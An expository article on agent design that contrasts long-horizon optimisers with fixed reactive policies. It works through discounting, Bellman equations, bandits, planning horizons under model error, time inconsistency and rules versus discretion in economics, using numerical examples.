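# Long-Horizon Optimisation and Fixed Reactive Policies in Agent Design

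## Policies, horizons and planning: the basic terms

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Examples include chess programs, delivery robots and, in the broadest usage, thermostats. Some agents optimise over a long horizon, which means they choose actions for results many steps away and can accept a loss now because of what it leads to. Others run a fixed reactive policy, a stored rule that pairs each situation with an action, and take a loss only where the rule prescribes one. The two are not real opposites, although researchers in agent design, animal behaviour and AI safety often contrast them as "long-term optimisers" and "rule-followers". A stored rule can hold the results of a very long calculation, and a program that calculates extensively at every step may ignore any results beyond the next step.

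### Agents, states, actions and rewards

Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, define an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which may be hands, motors or text on a screen. They keep the definition loose because they intend it as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. Even a clock counts as a degenerate agent that moves its hands without perceiving anything. Molina (2026), in *What Is an Intelligent System?*, adds goals to the definition, describing an agent as an entity that can observe its environment and take actions to achieve its goals. The looser definition is more useful for comparing designs, because we can compare a thermostat with a chess program without first deciding whether the thermostat has goals.

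At each time step, the agent is in some state, which is its current situation, including anything from the past that still affects the future. The agent takes an action, and the environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number that measures how good that step was. The reward defines the task, so the agent cannot change it at will, even if it knows exactly how the environment computes it.

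For example, a field can be empty or planted. When it is empty, the agent can gather wild food or plant a crop. When it is planted, the agent harvests the crop.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Gather | +1 | Empty |
| Empty | Plant | −3 | Planted |
| Planted | Harvest | +2 | Planted |

Chance plays no part, and the crop never fails.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation the agent can meet. In this world, a planted field allows only harvesting, so policies differ only in whether they gather, plant, or choose between the two with fixed odds when the field is empty. A policy has to cover even situations that may never arise. An agent that always gathers will never see a planted field, but its policy still specifies harvesting there.

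### Return, discounting and value

To compare two policies one needs a single figure for a whole stream of rewards. Constant gathering yields 1, 1, 1 and so on without end; planting yields −3 and then 2, 2, 2 and so on. Plain addition fails here, because both totals grow without limit. The usual remedy is a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. The discounted return from time t onward is then

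Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + γ³Rₜ₊₄ + …

where Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at time t, Rₜ₊₂ the one after that, and so on. As long as γ is below 1 and the rewards stay within fixed bounds, the sum is finite. A steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), so constant gathering has a return of 2 when γ is 0.5, 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. The formula also folds up neatly:

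Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁

The return at each step equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the following step onward. Many algorithms rely on this identity to work backward from the end of a problem.

Value is the discounted sum of rewards that an agent can expect from a situation onward under a given policy, averaged over any chance in the environment or the policy. A planted field has a value of 2/(1 − γ) because the agent can only harvest there. An empty field has a value of 1/(1 − γ) under the policy that always gathers, and a different value under the policy that plants. A step can therefore bring a low reward and still lead to a state of high value.

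The horizon is how far ahead outcomes count in what an agent optimises. A discount factor, γ, gradually reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps later keeps about 35 per cent of its weight; at γ = 0.5, it keeps about a tenth of one per cent. At γ = 0, only the next reward has any weight, and the agent is fully myopic. A designer can also impose a sharp cut-off, such as counting only the next five steps. Training often adds another boundary, the episode, which is a single bounded run. The training process optimises the learning system for the rewards within that run. A game of chess is a natural episode because, as Russell and Norvig observe of a tournament, the moves in one game mostly do not affect how the agent does in the next.

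An agent's horizon need not have a length known in advance. *Agent Design Space*, part of a textbook on artificial intelligence, separates three kinds of planning agent by their horizons. A doctor with time for one test and then one treatment plans over two stages, which is a finite horizon. A robot on its way to a room may not know how many steps the trip will take, but it ignores whatever comes after arrival, so its horizon is indefinite. The module that keeps a legged robot upright has no last step, so its horizon is infinite. Any stated horizon length also needs a unit, because the number of steps depends on what counts as a step, as the same text points out. A dog that comes when called gets its treat almost at once if "come" is a single action, but only after a long delay if each placing of a paw is a separate action.

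In the empty field, gathering gives a reward of +1 at the first step and planting gives −3, so an agent that counts only the next reward will gather. The field stays empty, so the agent faces the same choice at the next step and gathers again. It never reaches the harvest of +2 per step, because that requires planting first and taking the −3. For agents that also count later rewards, whether planting is worth the initial loss depends on γ.

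### Three questions inside one contrast

How far ahead do outcomes count? That is the horizon, and "long-term" in "long-term optimiser" refers to nothing else.

A planner is an agent that, when it acts, predicts where several courses of action would lead and picks among them. An agent with a reactive policy looks up its action or responds to a cue, without comparing future outcomes when it acts. Someone or something may have made the comparison long before. *Agent Design Space* distinguishes the designer's computation, the agent's own computation before it has to act, and its computation while acting. For example, an agent may work out in advance what to do in every state it could be in, and afterwards only read the action from a table.

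Behaviour alone can leave this second point undecided. Russell and Norvig illustrate this with the square-root key on a calculator. The calculator could look up the root in a long table, or it could run a few lines of code that start from a guess of 1 and improve it until its square is close enough to the input. Both versions display the same digits for the same keystrokes, so they realise the same mapping. Neither version plans, but the example shows that a mapping from inputs to outputs does not determine the process that produces it. The calculator also gives good answers without any internal statement of the standard by which its user judges them.

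A borderline case is a program that stores an estimate of the return from each action in each state and picks the action with the highest estimate. It compares actions when it acts, but it uses estimates made earlier. If an outcome has lost its value since then, the program's choice stays the same until new experience changes the estimates. Such a program counts as reactive in the sense used here because it makes no fresh prediction of where its actions lead.

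Learning changes an agent's policy in response to what has happened to it, whereas planning considers outcomes that have not happened yet. An agent can have either ability without the other. Russell and Norvig describe a dung beetle that digs a nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle walks on and goes through the motions of plugging the nest without it. The individual beetle does not adjust its policy, but evolution produced the routine by altering the policy over many generations. A description of whether a policy can change by learning should therefore specify the period and the process.

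### Four cases

An agent's horizon can vary independently of whether it compares options when it acts. Three examples from chess and one from home heating cover all the combinations.

| | Stored in advance | Computed at the moment of action |
|---|---|---|
| **Long horizon** | Chess endgame table | Chess search program |
| **Short horizon** | Thermostat | Program that searches for the best immediate capture |

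An endgame table covers chess positions with only a few pieces left on the board. Its makers start from the checkmates and work backwards, recording what best play leads to from each earlier position, until every position has an entry. In the simplest version, the entry is a move. A program with such a table may sacrifice a piece to reach a checkmate dozens of moves away just by looking up the move, because the planning was done when the table was built.

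A chess search program finds similar moves in a different way. It tries its own possible moves, the opponent's replies and its own answers to those, down to some depth, and then scores the resulting positions by how promising they are for the rest of the game. The depth of the search is how much the program computes, which is different from the horizon, or which outcomes count in its choice. A program may examine only a few moves ahead and still optimise for the final result, because the scores estimate the value of everything beyond the last position it examines.

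Suppose a program lists every capture available on this move, works out what each would win, and takes the most valuable piece. It is a planner with a horizon of one move, because it compares predicted outcomes when it acts. If its only available capture is a pawn with its queen, it will make that capture even if the opponent can then take the queen. More processing power would not help, because the program does not consider the opponent's reply. In a game with millions of possible moves, such a program might need enormous computation and still look only one move ahead. *Agent Design Space* likewise treats the greedy or myopic agent, which looks one step ahead, as the simplest kind of finite-horizon planner.

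The thermostat in the same text has two internal states, off and heating, and the room can be cold, comfortable or hot. A short rule covers all six combinations. The thermostat heats if the room is cold, switches off if it is hot, and stays in its current state if it is comfortable. In *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, Botti (2025) also uses a thermostat to illustrate how an agent links perception to action, but is reasonably cautious and puts the word "decides" in quotation marks.

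The thermostat is the hardest of the four to classify. It makes more sense to give a stored policy the horizon of the process that selected it than to say it has no horizon, although *Agent Design Space* does include a separate category for non-planning agents, which do not consider the future when they act. If the thermostat had no horizon for that reason, neither would the endgame table, and that would hide the most important fact about the table, which is that its makers optimised for the end of the game. A designer could write the thermostat's heating rule by considering only the gap between the present temperature and the comfortable one, without considering tomorrow's weather or tonight's electricity price.

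Learning can accompany any of the four. A complete endgame table needs no further learning, but a programmer could also fill a table of moves by trial and error and keep revising it. A search program may adjust its scoring after each game or keep it fixed, and some thermostats learn a household's daily routine.

An observer who sees an agent accept a loss for a later gain therefore learns something about the horizon behind the behaviour, but very little about what goes on inside the agent as it acts. In the field, a stored two-line policy, "if empty, plant" and "if planted, harvest", accepts the −3 without comparing anything. A planner with γ = 0 compares both actions at every step, yet always gathers.

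### The textbook classes of agent

The best-known classification of agents, Russell and Norvig's, deals mainly with whether an agent compares outcomes when it acts. A simple reflex agent doesn't compare them but follows condition–action rules, such as braking when the car in front shows its brake lights. That makes it reactive, a design whose reach roboticists have long disputed, but the label doesn't specify the horizon of the process that chose the rules or whether the rules can change. A goal-based agent predicts the results of its actions and selects those that lead to a goal state. When it starts to rain, it can update its estimate of how well the brakes work, and all the driving behaviour that depends on the estimate changes accordingly, whereas the designer of a reflex agent would have to rewrite many rules. A goal-based agent therefore compares outcomes, but it has no particular horizon,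 since a goal may be one action away or hundreds. A utility-based agent also compares outcomes, but it scores them numerically instead of only sorting them into reached and not reached, so it can trade speed against safety or a likely small gain against an unlikely large one. Its horizon is also undefined until someone specifies whether the scores apply to single states or to whole sequences of them, and with what discount. None of the three classes specifies whether the agent learns, and Botti, describing a later version of the scheme, lists learning agents as a separate class.

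## When it is rational to accept a loss now for a gain later

Planting the empty field brings an immediate loss of 3, so only an agent that counts later harvests has a reason to do it. In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, the social theorist Jon Elster used the ability to accept such a loss to distinguish human choice from natural selection. A process that accepts only immediate improvements stops at a local maximum, where every available step makes things worse. It will never reach a far better position that may require a temporary loss. Elster calls an agent that can accept that loss to reach the better position a globally maximising one.

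### Waiting and indirect strategies

In Elster's simplified account of natural selection, a population receives a stream of small random mutations. A mutation spreads if its first carrier leaves more offspring than the others, and otherwise it disappears. Each mutation that spreads changes which later ones would be useful. The population improves in this way until no available mutation would improve it further.

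Such a process cannot wait, in Elster's sense of turning down a favourable option in order to take a better one later. Suppose that form B of a protein works better than form A, and form C works better than B. A single mutation can turn A into B or C, but none can turn B into C. If B arises first, it spreads and replaces A, and C is then out of reach.

Natural selection cannot use an indirect strategy, which means taking an unfavourable option because it makes a very favourable one available later. Suppose trait B works worse than A, C works better than A, and C can evolve only from B. Carriers of B leave fewer offspring than carriers of A, so B dies out before C can evolve.

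People use both indirect strategies and waiting. Elster's clearest example of an indirect strategy is investment, in which someone consumes less now to have more to consume later. His economic example of waiting is the patent system, which slows the spread of inventions so that there will be more of them to spread. He doesn't count a bird that wears itself out feeding its young as investing, because it gives up its own survival for something different, its offspring. To invest in his sense, a generation would have to raise fewer young than it could in order to have more grandchildren.

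Elster claims that evolution has no general mechanism for reaching a global maximum, though it may sometimes reach one. Anyone who thinks a trait is globally optimal therefore has to show it for that trait. He grants that gene duplication can produce much larger changes than a one-letter mutation. A spare copy of a gene can also lose its function and later mutate into something better, which is a loss followed by a larger gain. But he thinks that the evolutionary importance of duplication is unclear, and that the changes it produces are small compared with the change from the horse-drawn carriage to the car.

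He also grants that a changing environment can help. A structure that evolved for one use may suit another, and a population can then reach an optimum that it could not have reached in a constant environment. Biologists used to call this preadaptation. Elster attributes it to chance, and the philosophers of biology Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, object to the word because it suggests that evolution anticipates future needs. Feathers probably evolved to keep animals warm and only later proved useful for flight, so no ancestor of the birds bore a loss for the sake of flying.

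Elster's remaining qualification matters more for agent design. He believes that step-by-step selection produced the human capacity for foresight. A process that cannot accept a loss for a later gain can therefore produce agents that can. Experiments are needed to determine whether neural network training has produced such agents.

Biologists have a reply to the claim about dips, which they call fitness valleys. Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013), in *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones*, studied digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves and evolve. They prevented all harmful mutations in some populations and allowed them in others. The populations that could have harmful mutations reached higher fitness, because a few of those mutations let them cross valleys that were otherwise impassable. Cowperthwaite, Bull and Meyers (2006),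 in *From Bad to Good*, simulated RNA molecules and found that initially harmful mutations often became advantageous while they were still spreading.

According to *Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty*, a population crosses a fitness valley extremely rarely when mutations take over the population one after another, because both necessary mutations must then arise within a single generation. A population that already contains many genotypes crosses much more easily.

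These results are evidence against any prediction that populations stay stuck on the nearest peak, but they are consistent with Elster's contrast. The harmful mutation survives for a while despite selection, and nothing favours it for the gain it may later make possible, whereas an agent plants a field because of the harvest. Covert adds that nobody can predict which harmful mutation will turn out to be useful. Even "local maximiser" may overstate what natural selection achieves. *Fitness maximization*, by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, describes genetic models in which selection alone brings a population to rest at a point that is neither a local nor a global maximum.

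### The Bellman equation and the field

To decide whether an early loss pays, an agent has to compare whole futures, and there are infinitely many of those. The mathematician Richard Bellman found in the 1950s that one equation for each state is enough. Write v\*(s) for the highest value that any policy can achieve from state s. Then

v\*(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γ v\*(s′)]

where p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s brings reward r and leads to state s′. The sum runs over every possible reward and next state, so it averages out chance, and the maximum picks the best action. Put in words, a state is worth the reward expected from the best action plus the discounted worth of wherever that action leads. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error),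 notes that these equations have exactly one solution when the number of states is finite.

A planted field is already known to be worth 2/(1 − γ), so only the empty one still needs an equation:

v\*(empty) = max { 1 + γ v\*(empty), −3 + γ v\*(planted) }

Planting is therefore worth −3 + 2γ/(1 − γ), while gathering forever is worth 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying both by 1 − γ gives −3 + 5γ and 1, so planting is better when γ is above 0.8. At γ = 0.9, planting is worth 15 and gathering 10. At γ = 0.5, planting is worth −1 and gathering 2. Delaying the planting does not help at γ = 0.9, because gathering once and planting at the next step yields 1 + 0.9 × 15 = 14.5, slightly less than planting now.

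Once an agent has these values, it needs to look only one step ahead. At γ = 0.9 a planted field is worth 20 and an empty one 15, so the agent compares 1 + 0.9 × 15 for gathering with −3 + 0.9 × 20 for planting. The value of 20 already includes all the later harvests.

Without discounting, the number of steps left decides the matter.

| Steps left | Total from gathering | Total from planting |
|---|---|---|
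| 1 | 1 | −3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 15 |

Planting gives a higher total than not planting when more than five steps remain. An agent that counts only the next four steps will never plant, however long the field lasts, because at every step it compares a total of 3 from planting with 4 from not planting.

The case for long-horizon optimisation is that an agent that counts distant outcomes can choose whichever of planting and gathering is better, while an agent that ignores them cannot plant even when planting is better. If later outcomes matter and the agent predicts them correctly, no horizon gives a better result than the one over which they matter. Gathering is rational for an agent with γ = 0.5, given the weight it puts on the future. Any mistake is the designer's, if they care about the future at γ = 0.9 but build an agent that discounts at 0.5, and so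 get 10 when 15 was available.

The same reasoning applies when outcomes are random. The textbook chapter describes a robot that collects empty cans and has two battery levels, high and low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, recharge, which earns nothing. Searching on a low battery risks a flat battery and a penalty of 3 for the rescue. Suppose that a search brings in 2 cans on average and waiting brings 1, that a search on a high battery has an even chance of leaving it low, and that a search on a low battery has an even chance of draining it. On a low battery, the next reward is then 1 for waiting, 0 for recharging and −0.5 on average for searching. A myopic robot therefore waits forever. Recharging is better when γ is above two-thirds. At γ = 0.9, recharging has an expected discounted return of about 12.4, compared with 10 for waiting forever.

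### Waiting, exploration and cooperation

Waiting is simpler to calculate than indirect strategies such as planting and recharging. Suppose an agent has one fruit, worth 1 if eaten now and 3 if eaten in two steps, when it is ripe. With a discount factor of γ, waiting is worth 3γ², which exceeds 1 when γ is above 1/√3, or about 0.577. An agent with γ = 0.7 will therefore leave the fruit to ripen but will not plant the field, so there is no single value of γ at which an agent becomes "long-term". An agent that discounts by the same factor at every step will also stick to its plan, whereas some other ways of discounting make preferences reverse as time passes.

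Exploration is an early loss that buys information. A bandit problem, which takes its name from the one-armed bandits of casinos, offers an agent several slot machines and lets it pull one lever at each step. Suppose that one machine always pays 1. A new machine pays 3 every time with probability 0.2 and otherwise never pays, and a single pull reveals which. The new machine's expected payment on the next pull is 0.6, so a myopic agent never tries it. An agent that looks further ahead reasons that a good machine will go on paying 3, and that after a bad pull it can go back to the old machine. Trying is worth

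(0.2 × 3 + 0.8γ)/(1 − γ)

against 1/(1 − γ) for staying with the old machine, so the agent should try when γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0.9 the figures are 13.2 and 10. In four cases out of five the agent will lose 1 and get nothing back. The try was still the right choice, given what the agent knew.

Most machines pay out irregularly, so one pull reveals little about a machine, and with several machines the number of possible histories soon becomes unmanageable. In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins showed that the agent can assess each machine separately by comparing it with a guaranteed payment per step. The agent may play the machine for as long as it likes before switching to the guaranteed payment. The machine's Gittins index is the guaranteed payment at which the agent has no preference between starting on the machine and taking the payment at once. The best policy is always to play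 the machine with the highest index. For the new machine above, the index is 0.6/(1 − 0.8γ). With γ = 0 it equals the expected payment of 0.6, and at γ = 0.9 it rises to about 2.14. The difference is what the agent should be willing to give up to learn about the machine. Gittins's result requires a constant discount factor and machines that don't change while nobody plays them, and it fails if switching between machines has a cost.

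In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, it can be rational to accept a lower payoff now so that the other player keeps cooperating. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. In a single round, defecting gives the higher payoff whatever the other player does. Now suppose the game repeats, and the other player cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. A player who cooperates gives up 2 in each round to keep the other cooperating. With discount factor γ, continuing to cooperate is worth 3/(1 − γ), and defecting from now on is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good once γ reaches 0.5, and at γ = 0.9 it is worth 30 against 14.

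The threshold depends on how the partner responds. Against "tit for tat", the rule of copying whatever the other player did in the previous round, an agent can defect once, accept 0 in the next round by cooperating while its partner retaliates, and then return to 3 per round. Defection therefore loses the agent less than it does under the permanent threat, and cooperation needs a γ of at least two-thirds. Against a partner who always defects, cooperating is not worthwhile at any γ, because it earns 0 instead of 1 in every round. The permanent threat also makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, since two players who both expect defection do best by defecting. If both players know which round is the last, the standard argument rules out cooperation altogether. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has any future cooperation to protect in the round before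 it, and so on back to the start. Six steps were enough to justify a loss in the field, but no fixed number of rounds is enough here, at least when both players reason in this way and know that the other does too.

### Early endings and ruin

The calculations so far assume that the agent never stops. Suppose instead that after each step it continues with probability 0.85 and otherwise stops for good. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* represents an ending as a state that the agent never leaves and that yields only rewards of zero, so the Bellman equation still applies. The agent receives a reward one step later only if it continues, so that reward has a weight of 0.85γ. With γ = 0.9 this is 0.765, which is below the threshold of 0.8. Planting is then worth about 3.5 and gathering about 4.3, so the agent should gather.

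For an agent with γ = 0.9, planting is worthwhile only if the risk of dying at each step is below about 11 per cent. Even without discounting, the risk must be below 20 per cent. This calculation assumes the risk is the same whatever the agent does. If gathering exposed the agent to predators and farming did not, the danger would be a reason to plant.

An investment with a high discounted return is still a bad choice if the agent would die before receiving it. Suppose the rewards in the field are changes in a store of food, and the agent starves if the store falls below zero. An agent with 2 units in store that plants immediately will starve before the first harvest, whatever the value of γ. It can instead gather once, which raises the store to 3, and plant at the next step. At γ = 0.9, this plan is worth 14.5, compared with 10 for gathering forever.

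In the original calculation, planting at once came out best because the two states, empty and planted, left out the store. A complete description of the state is one of three conditions that, according to the textbook chapter, rarely hold together in practice. The other two are accurate knowledge of how the world responds to the agent's actions and enough computing power. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and the chapter estimates that solving its equations exactly would take thousands of years.

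### Planning with a poor model

In the field example, an error in the expected harvest matters more as the horizon grows. If an agent with γ = 0.9 expects each harvest to yield 2 but the true yield is 1.2, it expects planting to be worth 15 but gets 7.8, less than the 10 it would have got by gathering. The error of 0.8 per harvest is multiplied by γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 at γ = 0.9, 99 at γ = 0.99 and 1 at γ = 0.5.

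Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied this problem in general and distinguished two discount factors. The evaluation factor is part of the task and determines how well a policy has done. The planning factor is a setting the agent uses to compute its policy. The agent estimates from data how the world works, finds the best policy for the estimated world using the planning factor, and then acts in the real one. The planning loss is how much less value the agent's policy achieves than the best possible policy, with both scored in the real world by the evaluation factor. If the estimate were perfect, planning with the evaluation factor would make the loss zero.

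They explain why a lower planning factor can help in terms of overfitting, the tendency of a flexible statistical model to fit accidents in a small sample. They fix the states, actions and rewards, then count the policies that could be optimal under at least one possible way the world might respond to actions. At a planning factor of 0, only one policy qualifies, barring ties, and it always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. As the factor rises, the set of candidates only grows. With 10 states and 2 actions, there are 1,024 policies that name one action per state, and at least 256 of them are candidates when the factor is close enough to 1, unless every state offers the same top reward. A lower factor therefore gives the planner fewer policies that could look good by accident.

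Jiang and colleagues then prove a limit on the planning loss for worlds without negative rewards. If the agent has seen n outcomes of every action in every state, then with probability at least 1 − δ

loss ≤ R(γₑ − γ)/((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + (2R/(1 − γ)²) √(log(2SAΠ/δ)/(2n))

Here γₑ is the evaluation factor, γ the planning factor, R the largest possible reward, S and A the numbers of states and actions, and Π the number of candidate policies. The first term is the loss from short-sighted planning, which shrinks to zero as γ approaches γₑ. The second term is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, which grows with γ and shrinks as the data increase. The total is usually smallest at an intermediate γ, and this value rises with more data, giving a longer planning horizon. The limit is of little use as a numerical estimate. With γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the first term alone allows a loss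 of 90R, when no policy can earn more than 100R in total.

The experiments provide stronger evidence. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds with 10 states and 2 actions and set the evaluation factor to 0.99. For each world they produced 1,000 data sets of each of four sizes (5, 10, 20 and 50 short runs of random behaviour) and tried planning factors from 0 to 0.99. The loss was high at both ends of this range and lowest in the middle. Averaged over all worlds, the best planning factor was far below 0.99 for every data set size and rose with the amount of data. The best horizon also lengthened with more data in almost every individual world.

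They found the same pattern in a program that had a perfectly accurate model of its world but could not search all of it. In a standard test problem where a robot looks for valuable rocks, the program estimated the worth of each action by simulating thousands of possible continuations. Looking an intermediate number of steps ahead earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations went from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000. Taking too few samples from an accurate model therefore has much the same effect as using a faulty one.

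An agent that values the distant future can still do better by planning over a shorter horizon when its information is poor. Jiang and colleagues scored every policy in the random worlds at γ = 0.99, however short the horizon used to plan it. When the information is good, a shorter horizon can lead to a worse policy. In the field example, an agent that knows the true harvest and plans with γ = 0.6 gathers for ever and misses the better policy. The size of the loss depends on the world, and Jiang, Singh and Tewari's *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* identifies features of its rewards and transitions that limit it.

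Later work mostly supports this. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) repeated the random-world experiment and again found that intermediate discount factors worked best, with the best factor rising as the model improved. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) suggests that a short horizon is especially useful when the agent sees only part of its situation. But *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that a low factor has helped in some settings and done harm in others, so planning less far ahead when unsure is not a safe general rule.

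A designer can use the data to choose the planning factor. Jiang and colleagues split each data set into three parts, computed policies from two of them and checked the policies on the third. No fixed planning factor did best at every sample size, but the factor chosen this way performed nearly as well as the best fixed one at each size. An agent can also use different horizons in different states. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes a method that learns how unreliable the model is around each state and plans further ahead where the model is more accurate.

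## When a rule fixed in advance beats choosing afresh each time

An agent in the field example loses nothing by recalculating its best course at every step, because each new calculation yields the same plan. This holds only if the agent discounts at a constant rate and nobody else acts on a forecast of what it will do. If either condition fails, an agent with long-term aims can sometimes get more of what it wants by fixing a rule in advance than by picking the best action afresh each time.

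### Plans that an agent will not carry out

Suppose an agent halves the value of any reward that is not immediate, however long the delay. It can have 10 on day 5 or 15 on day 6. Today both rewards are in the future, so it values them at 5 and 7.5 and plans to wait for the 15. On day 5 the 10 is immediate and counts in full, while the 15 is still a day away and counts as 7.5, so the agent takes the 10. It has learned nothing new since it made the plan, and it still values rewards by the same formula.

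Economists call it time inconsistency when a plan stops looking best merely because time has passed. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, traced it to discounting by distance from the present instead of by calendar date. Someone who looks forward to champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday has a reason that carries the same weight all year. If they care about the champagne more as the day gets closer, a plan based on the earlier weight may no longer look best.

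Strotz showed that an agent that discounts rewards by how far away they are will in general keep to its plans only if it discounts at a constant rate. At γ = 0.9 per day, the agent values the reward of 15 at 1.35 times the reward of 10, both today and on day 5, so it waits for the 15. At γ = 0.5 the ratio is 0.75 on both days, so the agent is impatient but consistent, and plans from the start to take the 10. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), experiments suggest that people and other animals often reverse their preferences as the smaller reward approaches.

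Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, generalised the result to artificial agents whose discounting may change as they age. Write d(k, t) for the weight that an agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. The agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a number αₖ such that

d(k, t) = αₖ d(1, t) for every t from k onward

All the weights may rise or fall together, but their ratios must stay the same. The agent that halves the weight of every future day fails this test. On day 1 it gives days 5 and 6 a weight of 0.5 each, but on day 5 it gives day 5 a weight of 1 and day 6 a weight of 0.5.

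A fixed lifetime passes the test. An agent that counts every reward up to step 100 and none after it will not change its plan. A sliding window, which always covers the same number of steps ahead, fails. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent can at each step either wait or collect a single reward, which is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. An agent that counts only the present step and the next always prefers to wait, so it never collects anything. An agent with γ = 0.9 collects at the third step. Game programs that search to a fixed depth also use a sliding window, but Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious trouble, presumably because few games have rewards like these. They also prove that small departures from consistency, such as rounding errors, do little harm.

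### Binding oneself or planning around oneself

Strotz described two things an agent can do once it knows it will abandon its plans. It can precommit, which means removing its later options or attaching a penalty to them. Or it can plan consistently, which means choosing the best plan that it will actually carry out.

Lattimore and Hutter illustrate the difference with a numerical example. An agent can take a reward of 4 now and stop, or take 1 now and continue. If it continues, it can take 3 at the second step and stop, or take 1 at the second step and 3 at the third. At the first step, the agent weights rewards at the three steps by 2, 1 and 2. At the second step, it weights rewards at the second and third steps by 3 and 1.

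| Course | Rewards | Worth at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 4 | 8 |
| Continue, then stop | 1, 3 | 5 |
| Continue to the end | 1, 1, 3 | 9 |

An agent that trusts its own plan starts on the course worth 9. At the second step, stopping is worth 9 and going on only 6, so it stops and ends up with a course that was worth only 5 at the first step. An agent that foresees this takes the 4 at once, which is worth 8 to it. An agent that can bind itself to the plan gets the full 9, so it should be willing to give up as much as 1 for that ability. Strotz similarly bound himself by having his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he gave up interest he could have used.

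For artificial agents this is a fairly weak argument for rules, since a designer can choose a consistent way of discounting. Lattimore and Hutter recommend doing so, partly because an agent that plans around its own later choices may find more than one stable plan. In the waiting example, "collect at odd steps" and "collect at even steps" are both stable. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) goes further and attributes time inconsistency to bad planning, in which the agent wrongly predicts its own actions. But consistent discounting does not help when the problem comes from other people's predictions.

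### Kydland and Prescott on rules and discretion

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, considered a government that knows how the economy works and has a fixed, agreed aim. They showed that if it picks the best policy for the present situation in each period, even taking full account of the future, it will generally do worse than if it followed a suitable rule. Fischer (1988) explains that this was a surprise because a government with discretion could always adopt whatever policy the rule prescribed, so discretion had seemed bound to be at least as good as any rule.

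One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. But if people do build there, the best response is to build costly dams and levees, so a government that always chooses the best response will protect the houses. People know this, so they build there. If they were sure the government would never build the dams, they would live elsewhere, and nobody would need protection.

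Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, give a simple version of Kydland and Prescott's main example, inflation. Let π be the inflation rate and πᵉ the rate that people expect. The loss in each period is

(a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

where a and b are positive numbers. The first term is the harm that inflation does, which grows faster as inflation rises. The second is the benefit of inflation that people did not expect, which can reduce unemployment and erode the real value of government debt.

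Suppose the government chooses afresh each period and treats people's expectations as given. A little more inflation adds aπ to the harm and b to the benefit, so the government raises inflation until aπ equals b, which gives π = b/a. People can do the same calculation, so they expect b/a. The surprise then disappears, along with its benefit, and what remains is a loss of b²/(2a). A rule of zero inflation that people believe gives an inflation rate and a loss of zero. With a = 1 and b = 4, the possible outcomes are these:

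| Policy | Inflation | Expected inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero inflation, and people believe it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Surprise inflation when people expect zero | 4 | 0 | −8 |
| Best choice afresh each period | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Zero inflation when people expect 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 |

The last row, which follows from the same formula, shows why the government cannot improve the outcome by choosing zero inflation in a single period. If people expect 4 per cent, zero inflation gives the worst outcome in the table, so the rule helps only when people believe it.

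The government wants the same things throughout, so weak will does not explain the failure. Kydland and Prescott say that it "is not due to myopia". The discount factor does not enter the calculation, because in this version today's inflation has no effect on what people expect tomorrow. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the result holds even in a society of identical households, so it does not depend on conflicting interests among the public.

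Patience matters again once people remember what the government did. Barro and Gordon suppose that after a broken promise people expect inflation of b/a for one period and then trust the government again. A government that breaks a promise of zero inflation gains 8 now and loses 8 in the next period. With any γ below 1, the later loss counts for less than the gain, so the promise is not believable. A promise of slightly higher inflation can be believable, because the government gains less by breaking it. The lowest inflation rate the government will keep to is (b/a)(1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 1.3 per cent at γ = 0.5 and 0.2 per cent at γ = 0.9. A patient government can come close to the ideal rule without anything to bind it, much as patient players can keep cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

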